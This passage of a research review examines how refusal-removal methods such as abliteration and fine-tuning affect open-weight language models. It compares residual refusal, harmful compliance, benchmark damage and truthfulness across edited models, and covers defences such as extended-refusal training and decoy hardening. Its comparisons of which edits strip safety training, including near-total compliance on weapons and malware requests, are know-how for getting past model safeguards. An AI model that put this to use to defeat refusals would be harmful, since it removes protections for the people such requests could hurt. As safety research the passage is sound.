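The closest comparison is between the two derivatives of Qwen2.5-32B. The version with further training complied with 96% of requests, and the version without it complied with 82%. Sokhansanj also notes that derivatives combining abliteration with further training were among the most compliant. Further training may remove refusals that abliteration missed. However, the Qwen comparison covers only one pair, and the two versions came from different accounts and ran in different software.

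Some makers deliberately combine the methods. Venice.ai, a company that sells access to AI models, commissioned a Dolphin model that used both fine-tuning and an abliteration-type edit. Venice.ai itself reports that the model refuses 2.2% of requests. As more makers combine methods, sorting derivatives into two groups by method will be less useful for identifying what caused their behaviour.

### Which restrictions makers say they lift

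Neither survey counts the derivatives advertised as removing only some restrictions. 10a Labs sorted repositories into derivatives, compressed copies, merges, harmful datasets and false positives, but did not classify them by which restrictions the maker meant to lift. Sokhansanj recorded each model's family, size and format but not its stated purpose. Some makers release models meant to lift only one kind of restriction, but these surveys cannot show whether such releases are rare.

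Even with the right categories, the search terms would make it difficult to count models with only some restrictions removed. "Uncensored" and "unfiltered" suggest the removal of every restriction, so a maker who lifted only political restrictions might describe the model in other terms, and the search would miss it. If the maker did use one of the search terms, the surveys would count the model alongside derivatives meant to refuse nothing.

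The GitHub projects suggest that many developers need only one kind of restriction removed. 10a Labs found 257 cybersecurity tools and 92 projects for sexual roleplay or storytelling. Several use Dolphin, a family of general-purpose uncensored models, even though a security tool has no obvious need for a model that also writes sexual content. One of the more popular roleplay projects instead uses a model fine-tuned specifically for explicit material. The model's maker may also have removed other restrictions, and 10a Labs did not test whether it refuses other kinds of harmful requests.

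## Audits of the refusals that remain or return

Most derivatives still refuse some harmful requests, even when the maker meant to remove every refusal. If the requests they still refuse mostly concern the gravest harms, refusal is tied to the moral seriousness of the request in a way that the edits do not remove. If those requests vary with the edit, the test set or the length of the answer, the remaining refusals are better evidence about how people remove and measure refusal than about the model.

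### Residual refusal in five pairs of models

The most detailed figures come from Young, who was testing a report by Weidmann, Heretic's developer, that direction-based edits often fail on the newest models. Young edited an older and a newer release from each of four model families, plus a pair of smaller Qwen models. For each model, the tool tried 100 versions of the edit, and Young kept the one with the fewest keyword refusals among those that stayed under a fixed cap on KL divergence from the original. He then gave the edited models a separate set of 972 harmful requests and used WildGuard to label the responses.

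The table shows the percentage of requests that each model refused. The basic edit removes the refusal direction r as it is, while the adjusted edit first takes out the part of r that belongs to harmless requests. Of the other two edits, one removes four directions and the other optimises the weight change without using a direction.

| Model | Unedited | Basic | Adjusted | Four directions | Optimised |
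|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 76.8 | 47.4 | 3.9 | 42.7 | 6.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.9 | 74.3 | 14.0 | 38.0 | 40.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 88.3 | 73.8 | 45.2 | 65.2 | 26.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 89.3 | 90.1 | 40.4 | 67.8 | 0.6 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 83.2 | 33.5 | 3.6 | 27.3 | 13.3 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 84.1 | 68.3 | 65.0 | 41.7 | 10.8 |
| Mistral-Small-2409 | 55.7 | 32.8 | 6.9 | 3.7 | 4.9 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 73.6 | 28.5 | 4.0 | 7.2 | 4.2 |
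| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1 | 20.6 | 13.8 | 12.2 | 4.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 88.5 | 54.6 | 18.0 | 21.9 | 18.9 |

Gemma-4-31B had both the lowest and highest refusal rates after editing, 0.6% with the optimised edit and 90.1% with the basic one. No version of the basic edit brought refusals below 98 of the 100 requests used in the search without exceeding the cap thirtyfold. Testing only that edit would have made Gemma 4 appear resistant to abliteration.

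Olmo-3.1-32B similarly refused 65.0% of requests after the adjusted edit and 10.8% after the optimised one, while someone else's published derivative refused only 0.7% of the same requests. The public derivative differed more from the original model than Young's best version did, so a looser limit on change may explain part of the gap. Young treats his figures as upper bounds on the refusals that remain, since someone more determined could remove more.

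The cap had a large effect on some models. On the search requests, the optimised edit of Qwen3.8-27B left 63 keyword refusals out of 100. Doubling the cap would have allowed a version with 21. For Gemma-4-31B, the count would have fallen from 28 to 9. Much of the remaining refusal in these models was therefore due to Young's limit on how much an edit could change, and edits with a higher limit could have removed it.

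Young had predicted that the newer model in each pair would keep more refusals under every method. None of the four larger pairs fits that prediction, and the small pair fits it with only one of the two seeds he tried. The OLMo pair comes closest to Weidmann's account. Before editing, the two OLMo models refused almost equally often. After the three direction-based edits, the newer model's refusal rate was an average of 37 percentage points higher than the older model's, but after the optimised edit it was slightly lower. The 37-point difference was the only increase that exceeded both of Young's estimates of run-to-run variation. The optimised edit did much worse on the newer Qwen than on the older one, and much better on the newer Gemma, but each comparison used a single run per model.

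A newer model can also end up with more refusals because it started with more. After direction-based edits, Qwen3.8-27B refused about 11 points more than Qwen2.5-32B, but it had refused 13 points more before editing. The newer Mistral model refused 18 points more than the older one before editing and about as often afterward, so by that measure it was easier to edit.

The answer depended on the source of the test requests as well. Of the 972, 772 came from four public test sets and 200 from a collection of malicious-code requests that Young compiled himself. In the Gemma pair, direction-based edits left 49.3 points more refusal in the newer model on the code requests and 6.8 points less on the public ones. The overall difference is the weighted average:

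(200 × 49.3 − 772 × 6.8) / 972 ≈ 4.7 points

Gemma 4 would have seemed slightly easier to edit than Gemma 2 in an audit with only the public requests, but much harder in one with only the code requests. The OLMo increase came mostly from the public requests, at 45.2 points, compared with 4.8 on the code requests. Many edited models refused none of the code requests, which limited how much the old and new models could differ on them.

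### Refusal, deflection, empty compliance and harmful compliance

A response that WildGuard does not label as a refusal may still contain nothing harmful. An edited model can respond to a harmful request in four ways:

- Explicit refusal, in which it declines.
- Deflection, in which it changes the subject or offers something safer without declining.
- Empty compliance, in which it appears to help but supplies nothing of use, because the answer is vague, wrong or unfinished.
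- Harmful compliance, in which it supplies the content, with or without a warning.

Young's automatic labels identify explicit refusal and harmful compliance but do not separate the other two. The HarmBench classifier labeled 75.1% of the larger edited models' non-refusals as harmful, the figure given earlier, while WildGuard labeled only 55.8% as harmful. The table converts these figures into shares of all responses.

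| Outcome | Using the HarmBench classifier | Using WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 32% | 32% |
| Not refused, and harmful | 51% | 38% |
| Not refused, and not harmful | 17% | 30% |

Between a sixth and a third of the responses were therefore neither refusals nor harmful, depending on the classifier. Almost none of these were breakdowns such as repetitive or blank text, which no model that Young edited for the main comparison produced in more than 0.6% of its responses. More of them may have been unfinished answers. About two thirds of the non-refusals reached Young's limit of 512 tokens (word fragments), and some might have become harmful if they had continued.

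The gap between old and new models depends on whether it is measured by refusals or by harmful content. After the adjusted edit, Qwen3.8-27B refused only 10 percentage points more often than Qwen2.5-32B, but the HarmBench classifier found harmful content in 48.6% of its responses, compared with 85.3% for the older model. More than a third of the newer model's responses were neither refusals nor harmful. Every method left the newer Qwen with less harmful compliance than the older one, even the four-direction edit, which had left it refusing less often. The newer model's answers also reached the length limit more often (77% compared with 45%), so the gap in harmful content might have narrowed if Young had let them finish. On average, though, reading 512 tokens instead of 256 raised the share classified as harmful by only 1.6 points.

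Direct evidence shows that edits can produce both middle outcomes, deflection and empty compliance. In Khindkar and Povarova's experiment, suppressing the features for system-prompt refusals turned most of the lost refusals into deflections. Suiche (2026) describes a case of empty compliance in *Autoresearch*, a practitioner's post about removing refusals from large open-weight models while they run, mostly without editing the weights. One modified model, Inkling-Small, answered a request with the numbers of a list but no items, and continued until it reached the length limit.

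Rob E Lee, another practitioner, had argued that removing refusals also damages a model's ability to stop generating text. Suiche tested this on another model, a Qwen, by giving the original and modified versions the same text and comparing how likely each was to end the response there. The probabilities were similar, but the modified model's own answers seldom reached a natural ending. This suggests that the endless responses were caused by the change in what the model writes, rather than by damage to its ability to stop.

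Young describes a defence called decoy hardening, in which developers train a model so that if someone removes its refusals, most of its answers to hazardous requests will be false. The defence does not try to prevent the removal, so a count of refusals would make the edit look completely successful.

In *One Pass to Break Them All*, Orr (2026) instead counts redirected, sanitised and partial answers as refusals, so his "complied" is close to harmful compliance. He ran Heretic on five safety-trained models of 8 to 30 billion parameters and tested them on 110 blunt requests in six categories of harm. Even by this strict standard, the models complied with 539 of 550 requests after the edit, up from 32 before it. The report comes from Alice, a security vendor with a commercial interest in showing that built-in refusals are not enough.

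The gap between Orr's 98% and Young's 51% probably comes from both the models and the requests. On Mistral Small 3.2, the only original model the two studies share, Orr found two failures in 110, and three of Young's four edited versions refused between 4.0% and 7.2% of requests. The HarmBench classifier judged about 77% to 83% of those three versions' responses harmful. Orr's requests stated their purpose outright, and his judge had category-specific criteria, such as working code for malware. He did not check whether the content was accurate enough to use, so some of his compliant answers may have been empty too.

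Orr also tested Dolphin 3.0, an uncensoring fine-tune of Llama 3.1 8B. It failed to comply with 47 of the 110 requests, compared with 98 for Meta's chat version of the same model. After abliteration, the number fell to 3. The 47 include deflections and partial answers, but they suggest that a model presented as uncensored can withhold a good deal of harmful content.

### Why refusals survive an edit

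Some refusals survive because the edit is incomplete. Young tested this on the four larger models that rescale a module's output before adding it to the residual stream. When he corrected the adjusted edit for the rescaling, refusal rates fell in all four, by 19.9 percentage points in Gemma-4-31B and 7.5 in Olmo-3.1-32B. The corrected edit also severely lowered Gemma 4's benchmark scores. Olmo 3.1 still refused 57.5% of the time after the correction, so the rescaling explains only a small part of its resistance.

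A derivative may also keep components that handle refusals unrelated to safety. Joad and colleagues showed this in edited models, which still refused many incomplete or impossible requests. It is less clear that these components explain refusals of harmful requests. A model that declines to plan an attack because it lacks information about the target might be using one of them, but WildGuard would label the response the same way as a safety refusal.

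Self-repair is another proposed explanation. When researchers disable one component of a language model, later layers sometimes compensate by contributing more of what that component supplied. McGrath and colleagues named this the hydra effect in 2023. Suppose a model refuses when a signal reaches 6, and an earlier component supplies 5 and a later one 2. Disabling the earlier component should leave 2, but if the later component then raises its contribution to 6, the model still refuses even though the edit worked as intended. Young cites self-repair as a possible reason some newer models kept more refusals, but he did not measure it, so the explanation rests on ablation studies done for other purposes.

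Prakash and colleagues (2026) propose a more specific form of self-repair, in which dormant "hydra" features become active only when an edit suppresses the features that normally produce the refusal. Self-repair could also consist of ordinary components contributing more after the edit, whereas hydra features contribute nothing in the unedited model. Hydra features would help explain why removing several directions sometimes works better than removing one. Young's audit measured responses rather than features, so it cannot distinguish between these two forms of self-repair, and hydra features remain an inferred explanation for his results.

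Training can also make refusals harder to remove. The evidence here does come from edited models, but from models that researchers had specially trained to resist the edit. Young describes three approaches:

- Extended-refusal training, by Abu Shairah and colleagues, spreads the refusal signal over many positions in the response. Abliteration then lowered refusal by at most 10%, compared with 70% to 80% in ordinary models.
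- Yu and colleagues trained a model while repeatedly deleting its refusal feature. Attacks that delete the feature then succeeded 10% of the time on Llama-3-8B, down from 53%.
- Xie and colleagues removed the refusal direction at random during fine-tuning, so that the model learned to rebuild its refusal without it. This cut the success of attacks by about 95%.

These methods work against particular edits, and other edits may get around them. Young cites a test in which an attacker tried 96 single-layer edits and kept the best. That edit succeeded 79% to 98% of the time against models with defences designed to resist harmful fine-tuning, and 99% of the time against models without them. The result shows how much an attacker gains from searching, but it does not refute extended-refusal training, because the defences tested targeted a different kind of attack. Orr notes that none of the models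 he tested had extended-refusal training.

Training that spread refusal over more directions may also explain Olmo 3.1's resistance, but Young did not measure whether this had happened. He points to a study of a much smaller OLMo-2 model, in which more varied openings to the refusals made removing a single direction less effective. In another model, however, Lan and colleagues found that adversarial training moved the refusal representation to an earlier layer without increasing its number of dimensions.

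A single direction also seems inadequate for removing refusals from the 753-billion-parameter GLM-5.3. Suiche's modified version complied with only 12 of 32 general harmful requests, and a more strongly modified version complied with 9. With so few requests, the drop could be chance, but stronger removal clearly did not eliminate the remaining refusals. Suiche concludes that refusal in this model is too distributed for one direction to capture.

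### Later text, reasoning and further training

Some refusals may disappear at the start of an answer and return further on. Suiche reports this in GLM-5.3-Flash, where he says the modification works for the first paragraph and then the effects of safety training return. His modified version complied with 21 of 32 requests when he cut answers off at 400 tokens, but with 16 when he allowed 1,400 and read the results himself. Another maker's release of the same model, with edited weights, complied with 28 at 400 tokens and 19 at 2,000.

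Those numbers may overstate the effect. Suiche changed both the scoring and the length for his own model, and a careful human reader might reject some of the short answers too. In his tests of other models, some long failures are answers that never end, which a compliance score does not distinguish from refusals.

Young found little sign of re-emerging refusal over a shorter span. He used WildGuard to classify about 41,000 responses from edited models twice, first on the opening 256 tokens and then on the full text of up to 512. Only 131 responses changed from non-refusal to refusal, while 385 changed from refusal to non-refusal, so models more often declined and then helped than the reverse. This doesn't rule out Suiche's effect, which could appear after 512 tokens or mainly in GLM models. WildGuard might also miss a late refusal that follows harmful content.

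A model that writes out its reasoning has another chance to return to refusing. In Reblitz-Richardson's test of an unedited GPT-OSS-20B, a planted argument about danger made the model refuse harmless requests, which shows that reasoning can produce a refusal. An abliterated model that still recognises harm might reason its way to a refusal without a planted argument. Young switched reasoning off for every model, so his figures cannot be used to test this. Suiche left it on for a model called Hy4, but the reasoning took up so much space that all 32 answers hit the length limit, which makes refusals hard to tell from unfinished answers.

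Young and Orr both tested single requests, so neither could observe a model that complies at first and then refuses a later message in a long conversation. Such tests also miss refusals that occur while an agent is working through a task with many steps, where one refusal could stop the whole task.

Evidence on further training is mostly indirect. The abliterated models with further training in Sokhansanj's survey were among the most compliant, but their makers may have chosen data that encouraged compliance. Suiche describes a case in which the developer, DeepSeek, continued training one of its own models to process images, which changed the weights throughout. The refusal direction that Suiche computed afterwards had a cosine similarity of −0.32 with one from the earlier version, so the two pointed partly in opposite directions. The earlier direction still worked on the new model, which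 complied with 31 of 32 requests, compared with 27 when the new direction was used.

This suggests that an old modification can still work on a model that has been trained further. But DeepSeek trained a model that still had its refusals, and Suiche applied the modification afterwards. Training an abliterated model on ordinary chat data is different, particularly if the data contain refusals. The model could learn from those examples to refuse again, as early chat models learned to refuse from ChatGPT's answers.

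### Whether the gravest harms stay refused

Orr's report breaks down failures to comply by category of harm. The counts in the table cover the five safety-trained models and Dolphin.

| Category | Failed to comply before abliteration | Failed to comply after |
|---|---|---|
| Child exploitation | 50 of 60 | 6 of 60 |
| Violent extremism | 113 of 120 | 7 of 120 |
| Biological weapons | 105 of 120 | 1 of 120 |
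| Chemical weapons | 103 of 120 | 0 of 120 |
| Phishing | 106 of 120 | 0 of 120 |
| Malware | 88 of 120 | 0 of 120 |

The severity of a request does not consistently predict whether it is still refused. Child exploitation requests have the highest refusal rate, at 10%, and phishing and malware requests are never refused, but only 1 of 240 requests for weapons capable of mass killing was refused.

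The child exploitation figure also rests on only ten requests, each given to six models, so a single request that every model misunderstood would produce all six failures. Orr attributes the remaining failures in this category and in violent extremism to misread requests and sanitised answers rather than surviving safety training. Misreading may well explain some of them, but sanitised answers are more ambiguous. A model might leave out the harmful part because some restriction survived, or because its training data contained little material of that kind.

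Cybersecurity refusals seem especially easy to remove. Of Young's 32 larger edited models, 15 refused none of the 200 malicious-code requests. Suiche's modified GLM-5.3 complied with all 32 requests in his cybersecurity set but only 12 of 32 general requests. Cybersecurity refusals were often weaker to begin with. The unmodified GLM-5.3 complied with 18 of the 32 cybersecurity requests but only 1 of the general ones, and Orr's models refused malware requests less than any other category before the edit. Gemma 4 is an exception, since its code refusals survived direction-based edits much better than Gemma 2's did.

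In earlier studies, too, the remaining refusals do not seem to track how serious the harm would be. The refusals that remained after Lermen and colleagues' retraining were mainly about copyright, and the derivative models in Sokhansanj's survey complied least often with requests involving bias.

The edited models still refuse harmful requests more often than harmless ones. Young's edited models refused 31.5% of the harmful requests on average, but none refused more than 7.4% of 350 harmless ones, with the possible exception of the failed edit of Gemma 4. Over-refusal fell significantly in 41 of the 42 models. An edit that weakens one shared signal would have this effect even if the models had no separate rule for grave harms. Harmless requests that sound dangerous produce a weak signal, so they stop triggering refusals first, while clearly harmful ones may still exceed the threshold for refusal.

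By Young's counts, the adjusted edit removed about half of the refusals by Gemma 2 and Gemma 4 but did not bring the two models closer to agreement on which requests to refuse. If edits left only a core of refusals for grave harms, different models should end up refusing the same requests. After the edit, Gemma 2 refused 45.2% of the 972 requests and Gemma 4 refused 40.4%, but Gemma 2 alone refused 206 requests and Gemma 4 alone refused 160. The two models agreed on about 62% of the requests, and models with those refusal rates would agree on about 51% by chance. Cohen's kappa is therefore 0.23, the same as for the two unedited models.

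Two edited versions of the same model can also refuse different requests. When Young repeated his searches on the small Qwen models with a second seed, kappa between the two resulting derivatives ranged from 0.08 to 0.79, depending on the model and method. Kappa tends to be low when refusals are rare, so the lowest values exaggerate the disagreement. Still, if the remaining refusals were a stable core of grave harms, agreement should have been more consistent, because both derivatives came from the same original model and were tested on the same requests.

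## Benchmark tests of capability after refusal removal

Removing a model's refusals usually does little harm to its scores on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, although a few edits have done serious damage. The edits that removed the most refusals generally did not lower scores the most, which suggests that these skills do not depend on the same mechanism as refusal.

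### Scores for 42 edited models

The largest set of results comes from Young, who ran five benchmarks on his 42 edited models and their originals:

- MMLU-Pro: 1,000 multiple-choice questions on 14 subjects, which test knowledge and reasoning.
- GSM8K: 500 school-level mathematics word problems.
- IFEval: 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit.
- HumanEval: 164 programming problems.
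- MBPP: another 500 programming problems.

The modified models' average scores across the five benchmarks ranged from 4.2 percentage points below the original model's to 0.9 above, and 32 of the 42 models stayed within one point of the original. Changes of 1 or 2 points on a single benchmark are too small to distinguish from noise. On HumanEval, for example, one more correct answer adds 0.6 points.

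OLMo-2-32B had the 4.2-point loss, after the optimised edit. Its MBPP score fell from 44.0% to 30.8%, while its MMLU-Pro and GSM8K scores fell by 0.3 points or less. The 0.9-point gain is probably due to chance and came from an edit tried only on the small Qwen models. The edited model still refused more than half of the harmful requests.

Across all 42 models, scores fell by an average of 1.3 points on MBPP, 0.6 on MMLU-Pro and less than 0.4 on each of the other benchmarks. Optimised edits lowered scores by an average of 1.2 points and direction-based edits by 0.3. The optimised edits can also change a weight matrix in many more ways (rank 50, compared with 6 or less), so the size of the edit may explain the difference.

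A derivative can refuse very few harmful requests and still score about as well as its original model. The four public derivatives that refused less than Young's best edits each had an average score within one point of the original's. One of them, made from Qwen3.8-27B, refused 1.4% of harmful requests. Makers tend to publish the edits that worked, so these four show what an edit can achieve, not the typical result.

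His figures for the 32 larger edited models give a correlation of about −0.16 between the drop in refusal rate and the change in average score, which is too weak to distinguish from zero in a sample that size.

### Five edits of Gemma 4

Gemma-4-31B had the largest loss in the study, and its results show that the damage depended little on how many refusals the edit removed. The unedited model refused 89.3% of harmful requests. The last four columns of the table give changes in percentage points.

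| Edit | Harmful requests refused | Average of five benchmarks | HumanEval | MBPP | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 90.1% | −1.2 | −2.4 | −2.2 | +0.4 |
| Adjusted | 40.4% | −0.5 | −1.8 | −1.4 | −0.2 |
| Adjusted, corrected for rescaling | 20.5% | −21.4 | −53.0 | −33.6 | about 0 |
| Four directions | 67.8% | −2.8 | −3.7 | −8.4 | +0.2 |
| Optimised | 0.6% | −2.2 | −6.7 | −4.2 | +0.4 |

The optimised edit removed nearly every refusal and lowered the average benchmark score by 2.2 points. The corrected edit lowered the average by 21.4 points, mostly because of coding, and the model still refused a fifth of the requests. MMLU-Pro and IFEval scores fell by about 10 points each, which, given the average, implies that the GSM8K score barely changed.

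The correction counteracts the rescaling that restores part of the refusal direction after an ordinary edit. In the earlier example, r was (0.6, 0.8) and the model doubled the first coordinate. For an output of (2, 1), the ordinary edit subtracts (1.2, 1.6), which has a length of 2. The corrected edit, in its simplest form, subtracts (0.96, 2.56), which has a length of 2.7, so it changes the output more. That leaves (1.04, −1.56), which becomes (2.08, −1.56) after the doubling. The dot product with r is then 1.248 − 1.248 = 0, so none of the refusal direction remains.

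A stronger edit probably explains some of the damage. It doesn't explain why the same correction lowered OLMo-2-32B's scores by 8.1 points on average but changed no benchmark score by more than 8 points in Gemma 2 or Olmo 3.1.

The loss is also poor evidence that coding ability depends on refusal. The study had no random-direction control to rule out general damage. Coding scores can also fall when the programming is no worse. Young had to fix a scoring tool that dropped the first word of every MBPP program and marked every answer wrong. An edited model that lays out its code differently could lose points in a similar way.

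### Why first-token KL divergence missed the damage

The corrected Gemma 4 edit met the same limit on KL divergence as the others, 0.1. That limit applies only to the first token of the answer. If P(i) is the original's probability for each possible first token and Q(i) is the edited model's, the divergence for one prompt is

KL = Σ P(i) ln(P(i) / Q(i))

Suppose the original model starts an answer with "Here" 80% of the time and "Sure" 20% of the time, and the edited model starts with "Here" 70% of the time and "Sure" 30% of the time. The divergence is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.7) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3), or about 0.03. The tool averages the divergence over 100 harmless prompts, which is quick because the model produces only one token per prompt.

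Checking only the first token of an answer reveals little about errors in the rest. If an edit to the model causes a fatal mistake in one token out of 200, the first token will almost always be fine, but a 200-token program will be free of mistakes only about 37% of the time (0.995 to the power of 200). This kind of damage most affects long answers that must be exactly right, such as programs.

Young therefore also measured divergence over whole responses. He took the original's own answers to 350 harmless requests and compared the probability that each model gave to every token:

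D = (1/T) Σ [ln p_original(y_t) − ln p_edited(y_t)]

Here y_t is the token at position t and T is the number of tokens. Values for the 42 models ranged from 0.004 to 0.279. A value of 0.279 means that the edited model gave the original model's tokens about 76% as much probability as the original did, on geometric average, and a value of 0.004 means more than 99%.

Across 56 edited models, including the corrected ones and the repeats with a second seed, the change in benchmark scores had a correlation of −0.03 with first-token KL (95% interval −0.29 to 0.24) and −0.48 with whole-response divergence (−0.66 to −0.24). Whole-response divergence is therefore a useful but far from reliable predictor of the change in scores. The optimised edit of Gemma 4 had the highest divergence of the 42 and lost 2.2 points, while the optimised edit of OLMo-2-32B lost 4.2 points with a divergence of only 0.055.

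The near-zero correlation for first-token KL may partly reflect the choice of models, because all 56 had met the 0.1 limit. Abliterlitics' *Gemma 4 12B Unified*, a practitioner's comparison of 12 public derivatives of one Gemma 4 model, covers a much wider range, from 0.05 to 2.28. The three derivatives with the highest KL lost the most on academic tests, between 3.5 and 12.0 points on average. Across all 12, the rank correlation between KL and academic loss is about 0.72. However, the four with KL below 0.1 all stayed within 0.7 points of the original's academic score, in no clear order.

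High first-token KL is therefore a reasonable warning of damage, but a model with low KL can still be damaged. A maker who relies on KL alone could publish a model like the corrected Gemma 4 without noticing that its coding performance had collapsed.

### Mathematics and unfinished answers

In a 2024 post, Labonne reported that abliteration lowered a model's benchmark scores and that further training recovered most of the loss. This recovery does not show that the training restored what abliteration had removed, because the model could have gained other skills that raised its scores by a similar amount.

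*Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (December 2025) compared four removal tools on models of roughly 7 to 15 billion parameters and found that mathematics was the most sensitive ability. Depending on the tool and the model, changes in GSM8K scores ranged from a gain of 1.51 points to a loss of 18.81 points. The largest loss took one model from about 71% to about 52%, a relative drop of 26.5%.

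Two of the tools, ErisForge and DECCP, did little harm to mathematics, with average changes of −0.28 and −0.13 points on the three models that had full results. The 18.81-point loss must have come from another tool or another model, because a loss that large on one of the three would have brought the average down to about −5.3 even if the other two had each gained the maximum of 1.51 points. The other tools were FailSpy's and an older version of Heretic than the one used for the 42 models.

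The later results do not support the idea that refusal removal is especially damaging to mathematical ability. No GSM8K score among the 42 models fell by more than 4.0 points, and the corrected Gemma 4 kept its mathematical ability while losing more than half of its HumanEval score. The 2025 comparison included no coding benchmark, so it could not have shown that coding ability suffers more. It also used strict answer matching on GSM8K, which may have marked some correct answers wrong because of their format.

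Edited models can also lose points by failing to finish their answers. The Gemma 4 model in the practitioner's comparison reasons at length before it answers, and sometimes loops until it runs out of tokens. Abliterlitics therefore reported GSM8K results for all 1,319 problems and separately for the problems each model finished. The table shows the original and the four derivatives that failed to finish most often, labelled by maker.

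| Model | Correct, all problems | Unfinished | Correct, finished problems only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.0% | 7.6% | 88.7% |
| jwest33 | 71.4% | 19.6% | 88.9% |
| OBLITERATUS | 68.1% | 21.2% | 86.4% |
| huihui-ai | 66.9% | 24.0% | 88.0% |
| OpenYourMind | 53.1% | 38.2% | 86.0% |

The overall score is the share of problems finished multiplied by the accuracy on those problems. For huihui-ai's derivative, that is 0.760 × 88.0%, or 66.9%. Almost all of its 15-point loss therefore came from unfinished answers, and Abliterlitics concludes that the model's mathematical ability is intact.

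That conclusion depends on which problems the model failed to finish. If they were mostly hard ones, its accuracy on the rest overstates its ability. The distinction also matters little to someone using the model, who would get about 200 fewer correct answers out of 1,319 either way. But it does help identify the fault, because an edit that makes a model's reasoning run too long needs a different repair from one that damages its arithmetic.

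Young switched reasoning off for every benchmark, so the small losses he measured do not rule out this kind of failure. A model can also still reason normally after an edit. The other eight derivatives in the practitioner's comparison left 6.9% to 8.6% of problems unfinished, close to the original model's 7.6%.

### Compliance and competence

A model that stops refusing a task may still do it badly. *Ablating Safety*, the May 2026 study of refusal removal for security work, scored refusal and task quality separately. Its full test set had 30 authorised defensive tasks (such as repairing vulnerable code), 20 general tasks and 10 misuse requests that a safe model should decline. The security score runs from 0 to 1, and unsafe compliance is the share of misuse requests that a model complied with.

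| Change to the model | Security score | Unsafe compliance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| Removing one refusal direction | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Removing four refusal directions | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| Training on authorised security tasks | 0.87 | 0.13 |

Removing one direction made the models far more willing to help with misuse but only slightly better at security work. If the models had much skill that went unused because they refused, the security score should have risen much more. Removing four directions gave almost the same score without increasing unsafe compliance, so the small gain did not depend on the loss of safety.

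Training on the tasks themselves raised the score by 0.41 and barely changed unsafe compliance. The training examples did not overlap with the test, but they covered the same kinds of task, so some of the gain may come from learning what a good answer looks like. The samples were also small. With ten misuse requests and three models, rates of 0.10 and 0.47 would be 3 and 14 responses out of 30.

None of the models had more than 3 billion parameters, and removing refusals from a larger model could reveal more skill. Young cites a study by Carleo and colleagues in which abliterated coding models complied with requests to insert vulnerabilities into programs, but their success rate depended on their size. Counting refusals would not measure that difference.

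Removing refusals has one clear benefit for ordinary users, which is less over-refusal. The rate fell significantly in 41 of Young's 42 edited models, all but the failed basic edit of Gemma 4. Many of his harmless test requests resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. Mathematics and coding scores don't reflect this benefit, because models rarely have a reason to refuse such questions. The judge model recorded only whether a model refused, so the results don't show how good the new answers were.

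### Whether safety and capability are bound together

The benchmark results are strong evidence that developers can't count on refusal removal to ruin a model's usefulness, at least for the skills tested. Edits have removed almost all of a model's refusals while lowering its scores by a point or two, and the edits that lowered scores the most removed fewer refusals.

The practitioner's comparison suggests the same. OpenYourMind's derivative lost 22.4 points on MMLU-Pro and complied with 67.0% of 400 harmful requests, while one by TrevorJS lost 2.0 points and complied with 85.8%. OpenYourMind had described its derivative as a test of a method meant for larger models. Young also cites work by Wei and colleagues, which found that about 3% of a model's parameters are critical to safety and that these are separate from the ones needed for general usefulness.

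Some evidence suggests that refusal and general ability partly overlap in these models. *Ablating Safety* describes an earlier study in which steering models through refusal features found with a sparse autoencoder also reduced their general ability. A feature can serve more than one function, so an edit to a refusal feature may damage a skill that uses the same feature, even if the skill doesn't depend on refusing. The benchmark results suggest that careful edits avoid most of this damage, but they don't show that there is no overlap.

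The conclusion covers only what short benchmarks measure. An average can hide a large loss in one ability. One Gemma 4 derivative, by coder3101, lost 16.9 points on a test of detecting sarcasm but only 0.9 on average across tests of everyday reasoning. All 12 derivatives in that comparison lost points on TruthfulQA, which tests truthfulness. A benchmark question takes one answer of limited length, but an agent may work through hundreds of steps. Over that many steps, a slightly higher rate of mistakes or unfinished reasoning could make it fail often.

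Standard benchmarks also leave out the tasks that the original model refused, which are the ones an edit is meant to unlock. The original model's skill at those tasks is hard to measure because it won't attempt them. Nikolić and colleagues, whose work Young cites, instead trained models to refuse harmless topics with checkable answers, then bypassed the refusals with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's restrictions. Accuracy fell by as much as 92%. Jailbreaks distort the request itself, so editing the weights may reduce accuracy much less. Repeating the experiment with edited weights in place of jailbreaks would test this directly.

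## Tests of truthfulness, confidence and optimism

TruthfulQA is the one common benchmark on which almost every abliterated model loses points. It consists of 817 questions with a popular but false answer, such as whether juice fasts detoxify the body. A lower score could mean that the model has become less reliable about what is true as well as less likely to refuse, but it could also have other causes.

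### Truthfulness, honesty and calibration

A model is truthful if its statements are true, and honest if they match what it holds to be true. It is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct.

A model that learned an outdated population figure and repeats it is honest but not truthful. If it learned the right figure but gives a user a more welcome one, it is neither honest nor truthful. A model that guesses coin flips and reports 50% confidence is calibrated, even though about half of its guesses are wrong.

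Honesty is the hardest of the three to test, because the tester needs evidence beyond the answer itself of what the model holds true. TruthfulQA compares answers with the facts, so it measures truthfulness rather than honesty.

### How much abliteration lowers TruthfulQA scores

Most of the results come from a multiple-choice version called MC2. The model writes nothing. The test looks up the probability that the model gives to each listed answer and calculates the share that goes to the true ones:

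MC2 = P(true answers) / (P(true answers) + P(false answers))

If the true answers to a question have a combined probability of 0.06 and the false ones 0.04, the score for that question is 0.6. An edit can lower this score by making the model more likely to state falsehoods, or by making it less likely to use wording like that of the true answers.

Scores fell in all 13 chat models that Arditi and colleagues edited. The drops ranged from 1.0 points (Llama-2 70B) to 5.9 points (Yi 6B) and averaged 3.2. In each of the five model families, the larger models lost less. The four Qwen models, for example, lost 4.6, 3.7, 2.5 and 1.4 points, from smallest to largest. Arditi and colleagues note that Yang and colleagues saw a similar drop in 2023 after removing refusals by fine-tuning, so the loss isn't limited to deleting a direction.

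Researchers made those edits, but the LessWrong post *What does abliteration actually cost* tested a derivative that people use, huihui-ai's version of Qwen3.5-27B, which had about 216,000 downloads. It scored only 0.66 points below the original on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but almost 7 points below it on MC2. Huihui-ai describes its method as crude. The method takes a refusal direction from one fixed place in the model and deletes it without checking the result.

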